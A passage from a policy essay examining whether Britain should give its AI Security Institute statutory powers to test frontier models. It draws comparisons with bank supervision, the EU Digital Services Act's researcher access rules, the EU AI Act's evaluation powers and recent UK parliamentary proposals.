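No study seems to have measured that directly. A researcher would need to compare what banks told examiners before and after a change in publication, and those conversations are secret. Kleymenova and Tomy (2022) came fairly close in *Observing Enforcement*, which studied a 1989 law that made regulators publish their formal orders against badly run banks. Afterwards, regulators issued more orders, acted sooner, and relied more on signs of trouble that the public could also see. The orders also became more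 complicated and contained more stock phrases.

The changes were larger where more people read newspapers, which suggests that the regulators were mainly worried about how they looked, though they may also have used public information more because banks were confiding in them less. If the same happened at AISI, publication might make the institute quicker to criticise a developer but more cautious in how it worded the criticism.

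Supervisors calculate the published stress test results from data, often very detailed, that banks must file, but what a manager admits to an examiner stays private. An institute could similarly publish its own scores for a named model and keep the developer's internal documents secret. That would protect most of the information that only the developer can supply, but not the developer's reputation.

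### Social media platforms

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives academics a legal route to the kind of data that Facebook used to share only if it wanted to. It applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The process for getting data that isn't public goes like this:

1. A researcher applies to a national regulator. She must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose her funding, show that she can keep the data secure, and promise to publish her results free of charge.
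2. The regulator in the country where the platform is based has 80 working days to decide whether to approve the project and request the data.
3. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can do so only if it doesn't have the data, or if access would seriously endanger its security or expose confidential information such as trade secrets. It must suggest an alternative.
4. The regulator makes the final decision.

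The platform can't pick the researcher or veto her conclusions. Among the six degrees of openness, this arrangement is closest to letting vetted researchers run their own studies through an institute, except that the regulator can order the company to cooperate.

Applications only opened in October 2025, so there is little research to judge yet. A simpler duty, to let researchers collect public data, has been in force for longer. Also in October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made this too burdensome, often leaving researchers with partial or unreliable data. In December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers.

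None of these companies left the EU, but in the Commission's view they gave researchers less access than the law required. That resembles a developer switching from deep to shallow access. However, the Commission could see what the platforms were doing and could fine them for it.

### The EU's powers over AI models

The EU's AI Act goes further than any British or American law in letting outsiders test AI models. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and other information from the developer of a general-purpose model. Article 92 lets it test the model if that information isn't enough to judge whether the developer is obeying the law. It can also test the model to investigate serious risks, particularly after a warning from an official panel of independent scientists. It can appoint independent experts to do the testing and demand access to the model, including its source code.

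These powers became enforceable in August 2026. A developer that refuses to comply or supplies misleading information can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The experts must be independent of AI developers, but they don't have to be civil servants. An academic could therefore test a model against its developer's wishes, which neither AISI nor CAISI could arrange.

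Much less information becomes public under the Act. Article 78 obliges everyone involved to protect trade secrets and source code. Officials may ask only for what they strictly need and must delete it when they no longer need it. The Commission doesn't have to publish its evaluations. An academic who found something alarming in an Article 92 evaluation might be unable to tell colleagues enough for them to repeat the test.

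No evaluation under Article 92 seems to be public. The powers may also come too late in a model's life to replace AISI's work, since most of the relevant duties apply to models on the European market. ENISA, which had to negotiate for access to Mythos 5, doesn't hold these powers.

### Britain's promised law

British ministers once planned to legislate too. Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* records a promise to put AISI on a "statutory footing". But the aim was to strengthen AISI's voluntary collaboration with developers, so the law might have protected it from closure without giving it the power to demand access to models.

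Even this promise faded during 2025. In March the minister Feryal Clark said that legislation was still coming and that the government would consult the public "in due course", according to Westminster Brief. When an MP asked in July whether AISI would get statutory powers, Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems "at the point of use". Three months later Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, gave a similar answer to a question about binding functions and described AISI's work as scientific research.

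This is a reasonable policy for an AI tool that reads X-rays or sorts job applications, because the medical or employment regulator knows what could go wrong. It doesn't resolve the question about AISI, which tests models before anybody uses them. In a House of Lords debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026), Lord Watson complained that the policy didn't cover dangers that arise during development.

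AISI's record gives ministers a better argument. By April 2026 it had tested more than 30 models, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in an answer reproduced by Westminster Brief that its findings had led to "tangible changes" before release. In the Lords debate that June, Lord Young of Acton warned that regulation would favour big companies with compliance departments. He also pointed out that Anthropic had given Mythos to AISI without any law requiring it, and took this as evidence that companies have a commercial incentive to care about safety, but three months after the debate AISI didn't get Mythos 5.1.

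Narayan's tone changed after American officials held up AISI's access. He told the Commons on 12 October that the government could not rely solely on companies to assess and manage the risks (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said in a speech quoted in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that his announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers.

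A week later the government proposed an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the amendment was meant to help officials learn how AI-related security incidents happen, and that detailed rules would follow after consultation.

Commentators disagree about how much power the amendment would give the government. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, thought ministers would have broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and penalise those that refused. Miller, whose company sells security for AI agents, described it in *Cyber security* as a power to gather information after an incident in which somebody had lost control of an agent. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of what the clause would cover,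 the minister said he might have to write to her with one.

Neither reading gives AISI a general right to test unreleased models. On Smith's reading, the bill could cover a developer because an energy company or data centre uses its model, but by then the model is usually on sale. On Miller's reading, something must already have gone wrong.

### Who would hold the power

Two parliamentary committees want much more. Ludlam, Beard and O’Connor (2026) report in *AI & Human Rights* that the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published in September 2026, proposed a statutory body that could test systems before they reached the market and withdraw risky ones. They thought a single body covering every industry might lack specialist knowledge.

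The other committee, Liam Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, had struggled to get a meeting with AISI. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in British safeguards. The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session. Developers had assured the MPs that they wouldn't release an unsafe model, but the committee found that each company set its own threshold and judged its own compliance, as Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* explains.

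The committee would give the legal powers to a new regulator and leave AISI as its technical adviser. The regulator could delay or ban a model, and developers of high-risk systems would have to give independent evaluators "meaningful access". ControlAI, a campaign group, would rather turn AISI itself into the regulator. In the Lords, Lord Tarassenko proposed making AISI an independent statutory body that would test models and advise the government and Parliament. He mainly worried that a future government might close the institute or change its purpose overnight.

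The committee's plan looks better than ControlAI's for encouraging developers to be candid. A developer can tell AISI about a weakness today without telling anyone who could ban the model. It would lose that protection if AISI became the regulator, just as pilots would have if the FAA had run their reporting system itself. But a separate regulator helps only if AISI doesn't have to pass on everything it hears. The committee wants AISI's evidence to inform decisions about risk, so Parliament would need to say which of a developer's admissions AISI could keep confidential.

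### Compelled companies can give the minimum

The strongest argument for compulsion is that developers could no longer refuse access. AISI could test a model even if the developer was annoyed with the institute, and could publish an unfavourable report without risking its access to the next model. Developers that cooperate would no longer risk launching later than a rival that had skipped the tests. In 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* argued that statutory powers should replace the voluntary system because it was failing to give people proper assurance that models were safe.

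But a law against refusal wouldn't necessarily produce deep access. In the worked example, a developer faced with many academics gained $4 million from shallow access and would have lost $3 million from deep access. If shallow access satisfied the law, the developer would still give only that. To get deep access, Parliament would have to reduce the developer's payoff from shallow access by at least $7 million, either by fining developers that held something back or by publicising that they had done so.

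Parliament could secure some of this depth of access by law, requiring a version of the model without safeguards, a minimum testing period and the results of the developer's own tests. It would be much harder to require the daily contact that Anthropic described in 2025, or the safeguard prototypes it chose to share. A company can obey an order to produce documents while volunteering nothing, as Meta's researchers reportedly did with the academics, and officials can't demand a document if they have no idea it exists.

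AISI's staff already know roughly what a cooperative developer can provide from their existing voluntary relationship with developers, so they could help to write the minimum requirements. Parliament could also let AISI keep its voluntary agreements and use compulsion only when a developer fell below the minimum. Developers might then see less reason to exceed the minimum, but the EMA and the Federal Reserve both have friendly dealings with companies they can also give orders to.

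### Foreign developers and foreign governments

Britain also has less leverage than the EU or the US. Most developers of the most advanced models are in America and China, outside British jurisdiction, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledged. Britain could still ban the sale of any model there until AISI has tested it. In the worked example, a developer facing deep access with many academics would leave only if it valued the British market at less than $3 million. Real developers presumably earn far more than that in Britain, but a delayed launch could also cost them far more than anything in the example.

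Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. Britain has no law requiring tests before release, so such a law can't explain its 7%. The EU's higher figure may partly reflect its stricter rules. Even so, companies released most models there on time, which suggests that developers will accept a fair amount of regulation to reach a large market.

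Compelling access is harder when a foreign government objects than when only a foreign company does. If the White House again asked Anthropic to withhold a model from AISI, a British law requiring access would force Anthropic to disobey one government or the other. It would almost certainly obey the American one, which had already banned its models once. Britain could then keep the model off its market, but that would hurt British businesses, and AISI still wouldn't see the model. At best, the law would give developers a commercial reason to lobby Washington to let AISI in.

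British ministers are wary of acting alone for similar reasons. When peers proposed an emergency power to shut down dangerous AI systems, the Cabinet Office replied that Britain cannot "simply turn AI off", and that blocking a system wouldn't stop people from developing or misusing it elsewhere (Mondaq, *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*, 2026). This argument is stronger against a shutdown than against testing, because AISI could warn British hospitals and banks about a dangerous model even if it had no influence over how other countries used the model.

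An international agreement would avoid much of this. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" in 2027, and 10 Downing Street says one of its aims is to let independent experts check how developers manage risks. But Donald Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The United States, which has the most important developers, may well stay out.

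### How compulsion changes the five premises

When the law compels access, the first premise, that access depends on developers' goodwill, is mostly no longer true. A developer that wants to sell in a country has to cooperate with the regulator there. Access would still depend on the developer's goodwill for anything the law doesn't specify, and for models the developer keeps for its own use, unless the law covers those too. An institute would also still depend on the goodwill of any foreign government that could block access.

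The second premise, that goodwill depends on discretion, then matters only for these extras. An institute might still want to keep some information secret, as bank supervisors do, so that developers talk freely, but it would have less reason to hide a model's name or soften a report.

The third premise, that academics reduce discretion, does not depend on whether the developer had a choice. A professor is no less likely to leak a document that a company was forced to hand over than one it volunteered. Parliament could set harsher penalties for leaks than a contract would, and the EU has imposed a duty of confidentiality on its outside experts. But compulsion would not reduce the security risks of adding more people and accounts, and unwilling developers would be more upset about them.

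When access is compulsory, the fourth premise, that developers would give less, is mainly about how much they provide and how candid they are, rather than whether they refuse. Drug companies and social media platforms both stayed in the market, but some of the platforms seem to have given as little as they could get away with. It is unknown whether compelled companies also become less candid.

That makes the fifth premise, that the loss would outweigh the scientific gain, much harder to defend. An institute with legal powers would risk losing frank conversations and some internal documents, but it could still carry out its tests. Those conversations can be valuable, but their loss alone would justify keeping academics out only if academics contributed very little, especially if the institute could admit a few under its own rules and reserve the most sensitive conversations for its permanent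 staff.
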